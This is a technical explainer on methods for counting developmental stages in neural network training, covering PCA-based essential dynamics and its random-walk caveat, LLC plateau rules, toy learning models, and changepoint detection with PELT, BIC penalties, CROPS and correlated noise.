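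They studied parameters rather than the outputs that ED uses, but the problem extends to outputs because the cosines can appear without random steps. Shinn showed in 2023 that PCA also finds oscillations in smooth signals that contain none. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on that work, Dyer and Kording compare the effect to a low-pass filter: if a signal changes slowly, the most efficient summary of it is a set of slow waves. A network's outputs also mostly change slowly from one checkpoint to the next. Hoogland and colleagues accept all this and say that Lissajous curves should be the null hypothesis for ED, and that a turning point isn't sufficient evidence of a developmental event.

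### What the shares of variance show

The language model's shares are very close to those of a random walk:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 83% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Regression network | 65% | 8% | 5% | 78% |

In a space with millions of dimensions, three directions capture 78% of the language model's movement during training, but three directions would capture slightly more of a random walk's movement. This concentration of variance is therefore not evidence that training follows a simple path, let alone one with stages.

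The match doesn't show that the language model's outputs moved at random, either. A run with sharply defined stages could have shares of 56%, 15% and 7%, because the shares measure how far the points spread in each direction, not the order of the points along the path or what changes in the network along the way. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three datasets, one of them a line drawing of a dinosaur, that have the same principal components.

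The regression network matches a random walk less well. In a random walk, component 2 has a quarter of component 1's variance, but in the regression run it has only about an eighth. Adding a constant drift to the walk doesn't obviously help. According to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, component 1 then follows the drift and the other components behave like a walk without drift, so component 2 should have about four times the variance of component 3. In the regression run, it has only 1.6 times the variance. A simple random walk is therefore a poor model of how the points in this run are spread, but this doesn't show whether any particular turn is a stage boundary.

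### Requiring turns in every pair

Hoogland and colleagues require turns in all three plots at once to guard against effects of smoothing. The requirement also bears on the random-walk objection, because it narrowly excludes the ideal random walk. Halfway through the walk, the curves for pairs 1–2 and 2–3 each have a vertex, and the two vertices have a common centre. The curve for pair 1–3 fails the test because it is a cubic with an inflection at that point, so it has no circle to turn around. Two of the three plots would therefore appear to show a turn, and the decision would depend on whether a reader saw one in the third.

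Forms also put constraints on the individual scores. If all three pairs circle the same centre, the squared difference between each score and the form's coordinate has to be flat by itself. For a score γ*ₖ*, with first and second derivatives γ*ₖ*′ and γ*ₖ*″, this requires among other things that

(γ*ₖ* − *qₖ*) · γ*ₖ*′ = 0

and

(γ*ₖ*′)² + (γ*ₖ* − *qₖ*) · γ*ₖ*″ = 0.

The first equation holds if the score is at a turning point or if it equals the form's coordinate. Hoogland and colleagues checked this for the six forms in the two runs, which makes 18 cases. In 12 of them, the score has a turning point nearby. They compared the values in the remaining six:

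| Form | Component | Measured score | Form's coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, second form | 3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression, third form | 1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression, fourth form | 2 | 68 | 63 |
| Language, first form | 1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language, second form | 1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language, second form | 2 | 33 | 33 |

Two pairs match exactly and the others differ by 3 to 10. The paper gives no tolerance for judging whether −31 against −21 is a success.

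Even the exact matches are weaker evidence than they look. The line from a curve to the centre of its osculating circle is always at right angles to the direction of travel. If the score on component 1 is at a turning point while the score on component 3 is still changing, the curve is moving only in the direction of component 3, so the centre has the same score on component 3 as the curve. A match like 45 against 45 therefore follows automatically when another score turns at the same moment. The ideal random walk passes the check perfectly. Halfway through, component 2 is at a turning point, and the curve and the centre both score 0 on components 1 and 3.

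The second equation is much harder to satisfy. If a score equals the form's coordinate, the equation reduces to γ*ₖ*′ = 0, so the score must also stand still. Together, the two equations require all three scores to stand still at the same time. The six scores in the table are the ones without a turning point nearby, so they presumably don't meet this condition. Hoogland and colleagues also say that the trajectory as a whole has no such standstills, although some of the two-dimensional plots do. The published forms can therefore only be approximate, and whether they are close enough again depends on the tolerance.

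The 12 turning points are arguably better evidence than the six matches. In an ideal random walk, component 1 never turns between the start and the end, and components 2 and 3 turn at different times, so no two of the three scores turn together. But at five of the six forms, at least two scores have a turning point nearby, and at the regression network's first form all three do. The exception is the language model's second form, where only component 3 turns. This evidence depends heavily on what counts as "nearby", for which the check has no stated limit.

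### Flat bottoms in the form potential

The form potentials provide another check. Hoogland and colleagues calculate them from the network's outputs without smoothing, and the curves still have flat bottoms. They would have a different shape if the raw outputs didn't stay at a nearly constant distance from the form, so this is good evidence that smoothing didn't create the turns.

It is a weaker answer to the random-walk objection. In three dimensions, a flat potential imposes three conditions on the centre, which has three free coordinates, so a suitable centre exists for almost every point of a curve that bends and twists. The ideal random walk is an example, with the score on component 1 scaled to run from 1 to −1. One third of the way through, the squared distance to the point (1, −0.75, 0.42), measured in the first three components, stays within about 2% of its minimum for almost a fifth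 of the walk. A plot of this squared distance over time would look very much like a form potential.

Hoogland and colleagues, however, took their centres from the turns in the two-dimensional plots, which makes the test more informative. Halfway through the random walk, the two vertices give the origin as their common centre, but the squared distance to the origin has a rounded minimum there instead of a flat one. A flat bottom therefore means little unless the centre comes from the plots. A further check would be to run the entire procedure, including the judgments by eye, on simulated random walks and count how many forms it finds.

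Hoogland and colleagues answer the random-walk objection by plotting each score over time beside the scores of a simulated random walk of 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the networks' scores resemble the random walk's waves only during certain parts of training. They suggest that some stages, but not all, may behave like a random walk and dominate the plots.

Together these checks make an ideal random walk an unlikely explanation for most of the forms, but they don't show that each form marks a stage boundary. Many other explanations are possible, such as a gradual shift in the part of the data that drives learning. The turns also can't rule out boundaries elsewhere. For instance, Hoogland and colleagues did not analyse the language model's forms during LM5, so the lack of a reported form there isn't evidence for or against substages.

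### How a known change bends the path

A useful example is a run in which something definitely changed. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a transformer with 51 million parameters on short stories mixed with a task that required recalling a value paired with a codeword. At step 4,000 of 10,000, the recall task's weight in the training loss doubled.

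The path of the parameters then bent, and its main direction after step 4,000 was about 71° from its main direction before. Xu compared main directions in windows of 2,000 steps and found that they changed fastest near step 5,000 in both runs. The bend was smooth and came about 1,000 steps after the change that presumably caused it. A detector that placed a boundary at the sharpest part of the bend would have found a real event but placed it too late. This may be relevant to ED, where forms and LLC boundaries are often some distance apart. But Xu tracked parameters, and outputs could react earlier or later than parameters do.

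### The effect of checkpoint spacing

The spacing of checkpoints can change whether a turn in the path looks sharp or smooth. Olsson and colleagues saw a sharp point in their models' paths where induction heads formed. Hoogland and colleagues used more closely spaced checkpoints and found a smooth vertex at the corresponding place in their own language model's path. The sharp point was probably a smooth turn sampled at too few checkpoints.

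Logarithmic spacing makes this more likely late in training, when neighbouring checkpoints are far apart. It also affects the components, because PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight, so a period with many checkpoints influences the directions more than an equally long period with few. Two people who save different checkpoints from the same run could get different components, and therefore different turns. Anyone comparing two sets of ED boundaries should check that both come from the same checkpoints.

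### The effect of centring

Ordinary PCA centres the data by subtracting the average of all checkpoints from each one. Xu deliberately skipped this step and instead measured each checkpoint's displacement from the start of training. The first component accounted for 78% to 81% of the squared displacement in every block of the transformer, which Xu took as a sign that training mostly moves in one persistent direction.

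An ideal random walk gives almost the same number. Without centring, the share of component *k* is

8/(π²(2*k* − 1)²),

which comes to 81%, 9% and 3% for the first three. A share of about 80% is therefore no evidence of directed movement. Xu has better evidence for that claim from other experiments, such as the finding that the updates made by the optimizer point along the main direction much more than chance would predict.

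Centring subtracts the same point from every checkpoint, so it leaves the differences between checkpoints unchanged. Xu's argument that centring would remove the steady drift from the data therefore seems wrong. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that the first component of centred PCA picks out any such drift.

Centring changes when the turns occur. In an ideal random walk, component 2 turns halfway through with centring and a third of the way through without it. In a run of 50,000 steps, removing centring would move the turn from step 25,000 to about step 16,700, even though the path is the same.

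Centring also affects the comparison with a random walk. Hoogland and colleagues' description of ED mentions a covariance matrix, which normally implies centring, but their formula gives one only if the data are already centred, and the description doesn't include that step. If they did centre the outputs, the language model's 56%, 15% and 7% are close to the random walk's 61%, 15% and 7%, but otherwise the right comparison is with 81%, 9% and 3%, and the resemblance mostly disappears.

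### The removal of essential dynamics from the paper

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the same paper as revised in August 2025, no longer includes ED. In a note with the revision, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues say that they removed this material and developed it in a separate paper, using a method called joint trajectory PCA. The removal isn't a retraction, and the five LLC stages of each run remain. But the version accepted by a journal uses only the LLC to divide the two runs, so the forms, and any stage count based on them, rest on the February 2024 preprint.

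## Why one signal separates changes that another merges

The loss averages many predictions into a single number, so it measures how much a network has improved but not what it has improved at. The path of the network's outputs records both. This difference is the simplest reason two detectors can disagree, and small examples show when it changes the number of stages they find.

### Two overlapping abilities

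Imagine a network that learns two abilities, *a* and *b*, each rising from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped logistic curve:

*a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t − d/2))*

*b(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t + d/2))*

In this constructed example, a network learns two abilities, *a* and *b*, which each rise from 0 to 1. The unit of time is one "width", the time an ability takes to rise from 0.5 to 0.73. Ability *b* reaches its halfway point *d* widths after *a* does. The loss is 2 − *a* − *b*, so it falls from 2 to 0.

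The loss shows two descents if its downward slope has two peaks with a dip between them. Ability *a* improves at the rate *a*(1 − *a*), and this rate has the second derivative

*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − 6*a* + 6*a*²).

At *t* = 0, midway between the two abilities, both rates have the same second derivative. If it is positive, the total slope has a dip there, and if it is negative, the total slope has a peak. It turns positive when *a* exceeds (3 + √3)/6, or about 0.79, which happens ln(2 + √3) widths after *a* passes its halfway point. The loss therefore has two descents only if

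*d* > 2 ln(2 + √3) ≈ 2.63.

At *d* = 2, the loss falls in a single descent. It falls fastest at *t* = 0, when neither ability is improving at its maximum rate.

Plotting *b* against *a* instead gives a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The path first runs mostly along the *a* axis, because *a* improves first, and then turns upwards as *b* improves. Its slope is *e*^(−*d*) at the start, 1 in the middle and *e*^*d* at the end.

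| Separation *d*, in widths | Descents in the loss | Midpoint of the path | Total turn of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0° |
| 0.1 | 1 | (0.51, 0.49) | 6° |
| 1 | 1 | (0.62, 0.38) | 50° |
| 2 | 1 | (0.73, 0.27) | 75° |
| 4 | 2 | (0.88, 0.12) | 88° |

The points (0.73, 0.27) and (0.50, 0.50) have the same loss, 1.0, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two coordinates. But a network at the first point has mostly learned *a*, while a network at the second has half learned both abilities. With 100 abilities, the loss would still be one number, and the network could change in 99 independent directions without affecting it.

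So the finer count can come from a real difference in timing that the loss doesn't show. But the table also shows that the path bends at every separation above zero. The curve is symmetric around its midpoint, so it has a vertex there even at *d* = 0.1, when the two abilities develop almost together. The path therefore gives no natural lower limit on what counts as a separate stage, and researchers have to choose how much of a bend is enough, just as they have to choose a tolerance for the LLC.

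The loss has its own minimum separation below which two changes merge, but this limit isn't very meaningful. If *b* reduces the loss by only a tenth as much as *a* does, the two have to be about 5.6 widths apart before the slope has a second peak. A minor ability can therefore fail to produce its own peak even though the network learns it long after the major one. Noise makes the changes harder to separate, because the dip between the peaks is shallow just beyond the limit. For two equal abilities 3 widths apart, the slope in the dip is only about 2% below the peaks.

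### Three modes in a deep linear network

In a deep linear network, the logistic curves follow from the training algorithm rather than being chosen to make the point, and the number of things to learn is known in advance. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns when it has one hidden layer and its inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance.

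A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength *s* measures how strongly the data link them. In data about animals, for instance, one mode might link the inputs for birds to wings and feathers. If *u* is how much of a mode the network has learned so far, gradient descent gives

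τ · d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Starting from a small value *u*₀, the solution is a logistic curve of width τ/(2*s*) that reaches its halfway point at

*t* = (τ/2*s*) · ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1).

The network therefore learns strong modes sooner and faster than weak ones.

For example, a network might have three modes of strengths 3, 2.5 and 1, with τ = 1 and *u*₀ = 0.001. The loss is half the sum of (*s* − *u*)² over the modes. Each mode's part of the loss falls fastest when the network has learned a third of that mode.

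| Strength | Width | Half learned at | Its part of the loss falls fastest at | Fastest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 8.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.45 | 3.11 | 0.3 |

The slope of the total loss has only two peaks, at about 1.26 and 3.11. The two strong modes are less than two widths apart, so they merge into one descent. The weak mode comes much later and produces a separate descent, although its peak is roughly 40 times lower. In deep linear networks, then, a plateau separates two stages only if the modes' strengths, and so their learning times, are far enough apart, which qualifies the picture of a plateau between every stage and the next.

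The outputs separate the two strong modes. Because the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, distances between the network's outputs on the training data equal distances between its values of *u*. PCA on the outputs therefore analyzes the three-dimensional path of *u*. In the plane of the two strong modes, a network that learned both at the same relative speed would move straight from (0, 0) to (3, 2.5), passing through (1.5, 1.25). The actual path passes through (1.5, 0.60) and (2.40, 1.25), well to one side of that line.

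The number of modes is a property of the data, but the number of stages also depends on timing. If the second strength were 2.99 instead of 2.5, the second mode would reach its halfway point only 0.004 time units after the strongest. There would still be three modes, but hardly anyone would count three stages. If two strengths were equal, the path in their plane would be straight, and the decomposition wouldn't single out two particular patterns.

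The formula is exact only for special starting weights that keep the modes from interacting. When Saxe and colleagues simulated training from small random weights, on 32 inputs with 1,000 features each, the formula was still a good approximation. It also worked reasonably well for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a study of nonlinear networks, still builds on the theory because linear networks isolate the effect of depth on learning.

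### Opposite changes that cancel

In both examples, every change lowers the loss. The LLC can rise or fall, so it can also merge changes that move it in opposite directions. If one part of the network becomes more complex while another becomes simpler, the LLC reflects only the net result.

Suppose a growing circuit adds 4 to the LLC every 1,000 steps. At step 10,000, some other weights begin to collapse, which subtracts from the LLC at a steadily increasing rate, reaching 4 per 1,000 steps at step 30,000 and 6 at step 40,000. The LLC then rises until step 30,000 and falls afterwards, so the plateau rule puts a boundary at step 30,000. But neither process starts or stops at that step, since the collapse began 20,000 steps earlier and the circuit is still growing. If the subtraction had levelled off at 3 per 1,000 steps, the LLC would have kept rising and the collapse might not have produced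 a boundary.

Something like this may have happened in the regression network. Its LLC rose by 149 during LR2, the stage in which it learned to use the context. Yet Hoogland and colleagues found that parts of the network had already begun to simplify during that stage. In several layers, the layer-normalization weights, which rescale each channel of the network's internal signal, began to change about halfway through LR2. Near the end of the stage, the embedding (the matrix that brings the inputs into the network) began to lose one of its five dimensions. The LLC's rise slowed at about the same time, but the LLC did not begin to fall until step 40,000, the start of LR3.

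If a channel's normalization weight and the constant added after it are both zero, the next layer's weights for that channel have no effect, which lowers the LLC. Many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero in LR3 and LR4, and the LLC fell by 12.3 in LR3 and 44.1 in LR4. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that these weights going to zero explains part of the fall, but they don't know how much. Nobody has separated the rises in the LLC from the falls within LR2.

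Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer version of their two-layer language model. At step 900, both models most closely matched the frequencies of token pairs in the training data and began to make real use of word position. The two-layer model's LLC rose throughout the first 900 steps, but the one-layer model's appeared to fall between steps 400 and 900, which gave it an additional stage boundary. The fall may reflect a simplification that also happened in the two-layer model, where growth in the second layer outweighed it. This is speculation, since Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the drop closely.

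Cancellation can also happen in the loss. Early in LR2, the regression network got better at predictions near the start of each sequence and temporarily got worse at later ones, and the overall loss averages the two changes. At around step 23,000, the network stopped getting better at refining an estimate with further examples, but it kept getting better at locating the task for the rest of the run. Separate curves for the two abilities show this difference, while the overall loss just keeps falling.

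Some changes barely affect the average loss. Between about steps 75,000 and 130,000, the regression network got worse on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance. Such inputs almost never appeared in training, so the loss continued to fall. A test on rescaled inputs shows this change clearly, but researchers have to think of running it.

### A heuristic that runs out

Hoogland and colleagues explain forms with a toy model combining an average that hides its parts with abilities that develop at different speeds. In that model, *E* is the distance to a quickly learned heuristic on some inputs, and *S* is the error on the rest.

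For squared error, the gradient of the loss splits exactly into three parts:

∇(loss) = ∇*E* + ∇*S* + *R*

The remainder is

*R* = 2⟨*g* − *y*, ∇*f*⟩,

where *f* stands for the network's outputs, *g* for the heuristic's and *y* for the correct ones, and the angle brackets sum over the inputs with a heuristic. This is the pull towards the correct answers that the toy model leaves out as comparatively weak.

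A network can come close to a heuristic during training even if the heuristic is not nearly correct. Suppose the correct outputs on two inputs are (1, 1), the heuristic gives (1, 0), and the network starts at (0, 0). The heuristic is as far from the correct outputs as it is from the starting point. But if the network's weights can change its first output 100 times more easily than its second, it will get the first output right, and so come close to the heuristic, long before it gets the second right.

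In the example, the pause ends because of *R*. Once the network has matched the heuristic, ∇*E* is zero and only *R* still changes the network's outputs on these inputs. It slowly raises the second output, which moves the network away from the heuristic and increases *E*, so *E* has a minimum in the middle of training.

The language model had a similar minimum. Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with the bigram distribution, which gives the probability of each next token from the current token alone. The model came closest to this distribution around step 900, when its score was within 0.3 nats of the best possible value. It then moved away as it learned to use more of the text. The loss kept falling as the model moved away, by another 1.22 during the following stage.

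This is decent evidence for the general mechanism, though not for the whole toy model. The bigram comparison covers all kinds of text, not just some of the inputs, and it doesn't test whether the minimum is as flat as a form requires. It also requires knowing which heuristic to look for. Hoogland and colleagues point out that such measurements are easy to choose once someone knows that a stage exists and roughly what it contains. The LLC and ED are appealing because they can be used without this knowledge.

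### Progress that the outputs don't show

Some changes affect neither the loss nor any other measure of the outputs when they happen. According to Hoogland and colleagues, Barak and colleagues showed this in 2022 for the special case of networks learning parities (whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones). The networks improved continuously, but neither the loss nor the error rate reflected this progress. Such progress can come before a sudden improvement.

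Hidden progress of this kind doesn't necessarily add a stage. If the underlying change is gradual, the more sensitive signal may rise smoothly while the accuracy jumps, so the loss or the accuracy can also be the signal with more stages. Suppose a network must get all ten steps of a task right. As its success rate on each step climbs steadily from 50% to 80% and then 95%, its success rate on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 11% and then 60%. The whole-task rate might appear to have a long flat stage followed by a rapid one, while the per-step rate would show no boundary.

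In the language model, too, a circuit started to develop thousands of steps before it visibly worked. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer attention head reads from the directions in which the first-layer heads write. For the two heads that later became induction heads, this connection began to form near step 900. Their characteristic attention pattern developed only after step 8,500, and the model's gain from context improved during the same period.

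ED can't detect this kind of preparation because it is computed only from the network's outputs. A path through function space keeps more information than the loss, but two networks with identical outputs occupy the same point in that space, even if one is much closer to developing a new ability. The LLC depends on how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, so it could in principle distinguish them. The LLC has a boundary at step 900, but the model also began to use word position then, so the boundary isn't evidence that the LLC detected the new connections.

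### A smooth curve made of many small drops

Hoogland and colleagues link their toy model to 2023 work by Michaud and colleagues, in which a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small drops. Each drop may be sudden, but the sum looks gradual because the drops happen at different times.

Suppose a network learns 1,000 abilities over 50,000 steps, one every 50 steps, and each instantly lowers the loss by 0.003. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the loss falls by 0.006 from each checkpoint to the next, so the curve is a straight line and any reasonable detector would find one stage in it. The run can be described either as 1,000 changes or as a single steady process.

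ED doesn't recover the 1,000 changes either. Suppose each ability moves the outputs by the same distance, in a direction at right angles to all the others. The squared distance between two checkpoints is then proportional to the number of abilities the network learned between them. A high-dimensional random walk has the same property, so the plot of the first two components would again show a single smooth vertex at step 25,000. The full path contains every change, but the three components people plot merge nearly all of them.

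The language model's shares of variance resemble a random walk's, but the model may instead have learned a great many unrelated things one after another, which we would expect to produce similar shares.

Choices that seem to have little to do with stages, such as vocabulary size, can affect how far the small drops spread out. Hoogland and colleagues think the language model's small vocabulary may have made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, since each pair of tokens is rarer in a larger vocabulary. If rarer pairs take longer to learn, a larger vocabulary would spread this learning over more of the run and make the boundary less distinct.

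### Splitting the loss to find the drops

If a smooth loss hides separate changes, splitting the loss into suitable parts should reveal them. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. It compared a normally trained model with one whose training suppressed syntactic attention structure, the pattern of attention heads linking grammatically related words. The signal was how well each model used the surrounding words, measured separately for different context lengths.

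The normal model improved suddenly at every context length at the same time. In the other model, the improvements came one after another, from the longest context to the shortest, and the overall validation loss declined smoothly. The two models closely resemble the two-ability example, with the separation *d* near zero for the normal model and larger for the other. However, the normal model's improvements may only appear simultaneous, because they came later in training, when its checkpoints were further apart. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* also raises this caveat.

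That test relies on researchers choosing the right way to split the data. A more recent method, POLCA, tries to find the split automatically. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) present it in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, where they argue that breakthroughs happen frequently throughout training and that the loss obscures them by reducing all variation to one number. POLCA breaks down changes in the loss along different directions in the low-dimensional subspace where training takes place, then groups examples whose loss changes in similar ways.

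Separating the directions matters because changes can cancel even within a single example. For a small update, the change in an example's loss is approximately the sum of the effects of moving along each direction. If one direction lowers the loss by 0.3 and another raises it by 0.3, the total loss barely changes, so grouping examples by total loss would miss both effects.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on synthetic arithmetic and English text, and found groups of examples that correspond to interpretable breakthroughs in the model's abilities. This supports the view that a smooth loss can hide real changes. The arithmetic test is probably more convincing, because researchers know which skills a synthetic task requires. With English text, someone has to work out what the examples in a group have in common after the method has found it, and they may see a pattern that isn't there.

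However, the number of stages can depend on how finely one splits the loss. In the run with 1,000 abilities, ten groups of 100 consecutive abilities would give ten gradual descents of about 5,000 steps each, while one group per ability would give 1,000 sudden drops.

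## What threshold and penalty settings explain

Two people can get different numbers of stages from the same training run only because they set the detector's threshold or penalty differently. To test whether this explains a particular disagreement, one has to vary the settings and track both the number of boundaries and their locations.

### A price for every segment

In changepoint detection the main setting is usually a price for each segment. Take a signal with one value at each of *n* checkpoints and cut it into *k* segments. A cost function *C* measures how badly each segment fits an assumed shape, such as a constant level. The best division is the one that minimizes

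*C*(segment 1) + … + *C*(segment *k*) + *kP*,

where *P* is the changepoint penalty. Cutting a segment in two never makes the fit worse, so with *P* = 0 the best division would give every checkpoint its own segment.

Suppose the signal is 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, the error of a segment is the sum of squared distances from its mean, and each segment adds a penalty *P*. A single segment has a mean of 1.5 and an error of 13.5, so its total is 13.5 + *P*. Two segments, split in the middle, have no error, so their total is 2*P*. Minimizing the total gives two stages if *P* is below 13.5 and one if it is above.

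A signal with 200 checkpoints has 2¹⁹⁹ possible divisions, far too many to try. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2012), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced an algorithm called PELT that finds the best one anyway. It moves through the signal from left to right. Write *F(t)* for the lowest possible total over the first *t* values, with *F*(0) = 0. If the last boundary before *t* comes after value *s*, the values up to *s* should themselves have the cheapest division, so

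*F(t)* = min over *s* < *t* of [ *F(s)* + *C(s+1, …, t)* + *P* ].

PELT also discards candidates as it goes. If

*F(s)* + *C(s+1, …, t)* ≥ *F(t)*,

then a last boundary at *s* can never beat a last boundary at *t* for any later point in the signal, because cutting the segment at *t* would only improve its fit. In the six-value example with *P* = 5, the boundary after the third value is the only earlier candidate left once the algorithm has processed the fifth.

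According to *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014), PELT's computing time grows at most with the square of *n*, and only in proportion to *n* under certain conditions. The most important condition is that the number of changepoints grows with the length of the data. A training run with only a few stages doesn't meet this condition, but the extra computing time hardly matters for a few hundred checkpoints. A more important limitation is that PELT is exact only in the sense that it finds the optimal division for the chosen *C* and *P*, even if the boundaries don't mark meaningful changes.

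### Choosing the penalty

A common choice for *P* comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds log *n* for every number that a model has to estimate. An additional segment brings two such numbers, its level and the position of its boundary. If the cost is the squared distance divided by the noise variance σ², this gives

*P* = 2 log *n*,

or about 10.6 for 200 checkpoints. If there is really no change, a boundary at one given place then passes by luck about once in 900 tries, although a detector searches many places.

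A modified BIC takes into account that a boundary's position is not an ordinary parameter. Its penalty is 3 log *n* per boundary plus the sum of log(segment length / *n*) over all segments, which is negative. For 200 checkpoints, the penalty for a single boundary is about 14.5 if it is in the middle and 10.6 if it is right next to the first checkpoint. The modified BIC therefore tends to give fewer boundaries than the ordinary one, especially if they are evenly spaced.

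Under either rule, the number of stages can depend on how often the network was saved. Going from 200 checkpoints to 5,000 raises 2 log *n* only from 10.6 to 17.0 but provides 25 times as many measurements. A shift of 0.3σ halfway through the run would be too small to detect with 200 checkpoints but detectable with 5,000, if the noise is independent across checkpoints.

*Computationally efficient changepoint detection for a range of penalties* (Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2017) introduces CROPS, a method for finding the best divisions across a range of *P* instead of defending one value. It works because the total for the best division into *k* segments is a straight line in *P* with slope *k*. CROPS runs PELT at the lowest and highest penalties of interest, calculates where the two resulting lines cross, and runs PELT again at that point. If this finds a new division, CROPS repeats the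 procedure on both sides of the point. The number of runs grows only with the difference between the numbers of segments found at the lowest and highest penalties.

Some stage counts may not appear at any penalty. Imagine 100 checkpoints of which the first 40 are at level 0, the next 20 at level 2σ and the last 40 at level 0 again. Ignoring noise, the best fits with one, two and three segments have squared errors of 64, 53.3 and 0, in units of σ². Adding a penalty of *P* = 32 per segment gives totals of 96, 117.3 and 96. The best division has three segments when *P* is below 32 and one when it is above. No penalty gives two, because a single cut fits a temporary bump poorly. If another detector found two stages in this run, no value of *P* would make the counts match.

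### The tolerance of the plateau rule

The tolerance in the LLC plateau rule does much the same job as *P*. Raising *P* removes boundaries and loosening the tolerance adds them. Hoogland and colleagues tried a looser tolerance on the regression network and found four more candidate boundaries. Together with the sign changes, which need no tolerance, this gives three counts for one signal on one run:

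| Tolerance | Boundaries, in thousands of steps | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (sign changes only) | 40, 320 | 3 |
| Published | 1, 40, 126, 320 | 5 |
| Looser | 1, 7.5, 23, 40, 80, 126, 220, 320 | 9 |

The first row follows from the published stage types, so it isn't a separate result. Hoogland and colleagues don't give a number for the looser tolerance either. Their labels also don't quite follow the rule, since they list step 320,000 as a near-plateau even though the LLC falls before it and rises after it.

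A range from three to nine stages is wider than most of the differences between signals. The loss shows roughly three stages in this run, and the four forms in essential dynamics would divide the run into five. The choice of tolerance alone could explain why the LLC gives nine stages and the loss gives three.

But the two kinds of setting work differently. A penalty weighs the size of a change and the number of checkpoints on either side against the noise. The tolerance applies only to the slope at one point, so a pause between two tiny rises can pass as easily as a pause between two large ones. Loosening the tolerance also can't produce more boundaries than the smoothed curve has local minima of its absolute slope.

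### How much noise a change can survive

With a penalty one can calculate which of the LLC changes are large enough to count. Suppose the signal shifts by Δ in the middle of *m* checkpoints. Fitting one level to all of them leaves every checkpoint Δ/2 away from the mean, which adds *m*Δ²/(4σ²) to the cost. A second segment removes this amount and costs *P*, so the detector accepts the shift, on average, if

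*m* > 4*P*σ²/Δ².

For σ, a rough figure is the 4.2 that Hoogland and colleagues report as the spread between repeated LLC estimates in the regression run. With *P* = 10.6, the changes over the five stages would need the following numbers of checkpoints if each were a sudden shift:

| Stage | Change in the LLC | Checkpoints needed |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | +21.4 | 2 |
| LR2 | +149 | 2 |
| LR3 | −12.3 | 5 |
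| LR4 | −44.1 | 2 |
| LR5 | +3.56 | 59 |

Detecting a shift takes at least two checkpoints, one on each side. With exactly the calculated number of checkpoints, noise pushes the saving below *P* about half the time, and the shift is missed. Detecting it nine times out of ten takes roughly twice as many checkpoints.

The first four changes are much larger than the noise, but the rise in LR5 is smaller than the spread of a single estimate. It also isn't sudden. If the LLC climbed steadily by 3.56 over the roughly 40 checkpoints in LR5, splitting them into two levels would save only about 1.8, far less than 10.6. The end of the large fall in LR4 still supports the boundary at step 320,000, but the data hardly show whether the LLC rises afterwards or stays flat. This is a problem for the plateau rule, because the slope of a flat, noisy curve can cross zero several times, and setting the tolerance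 to zero doesn't prevent that.

The 4.2 is an average over the whole run, and the noise may be larger at some checkpoints than at others. Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same random draws at every checkpoint. An error that all the estimates share moves the whole curve up or down without creating a shift, so 4.2 may overstate the noise that could create one.

### Errors that resemble their neighbours

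All these calculations assume that errors at successive checkpoints are independent. In practice, errors at neighbouring checkpoints are often correlated, for instance after the signal has been smoothed. A run of errors in the same direction then looks like a change in the signal's level.

Suppose each error keeps 80% of the previous one and adds some fresh noise. The average over a long segment then varies nine times as much as it would with independent errors of the same size, since

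(1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9.

When the noise is correlated, a saving of 10.6 is no more surprising than a saving of 1.2 is when the noise is independent. In a signal without any change, a boundary at a given place in the middle of a long stretch then passes about 28% of the time, instead of once in 900 tries. This inflates the number of boundaries found, and searching over many places inflates it further.

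Estimating σ from the differences between neighbouring checkpoints, a common shortcut, makes the problem worse. Correlated errors barely differ from one checkpoint to the next, so in this example the shortcut gives a variance five times too small. This makes every apparent improvement in fit five times too large.

Multiplying *P* by nine, to about 95, would correct for the correlation if σ is right. But the detector would then also need nine times as many checkpoints to detect a real change, so the shift of 12.3 would need about 45 instead of 5. The documentation for the changepoint package *cpop* (2022) warns that its default penalty assumes independent noise. When the noise isn't independent, it recommends using CROPS to compare the divisions over a range of penalties. This comparison shows how much the count depends on the penalty, but not which penalty is right.

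### When the assumed shape is wrong

The cost function can matter even more than the penalty. Suppose a signal climbs in a straight line by a total of *H* over *n* checkpoints, and a detector fits constant levels to it. With *k* equal segments, the signal rises by *H*/*k* within each one, and the squared distance from the segment's mean averages *H*²/(12*k*²). The total is

*nH*²/(12σ²*k*²) + *kP*,

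which is lowest near

*k* = (*nH*²/(6*P*σ²))^(1/3).

For *n* = 200, *H* = 1, σ = 0.05 and *P* = 10.6, the best number of segments is 11. A cost function that measures distance from a straight line gives one segment, which is correct because the process does not change along the ramp.

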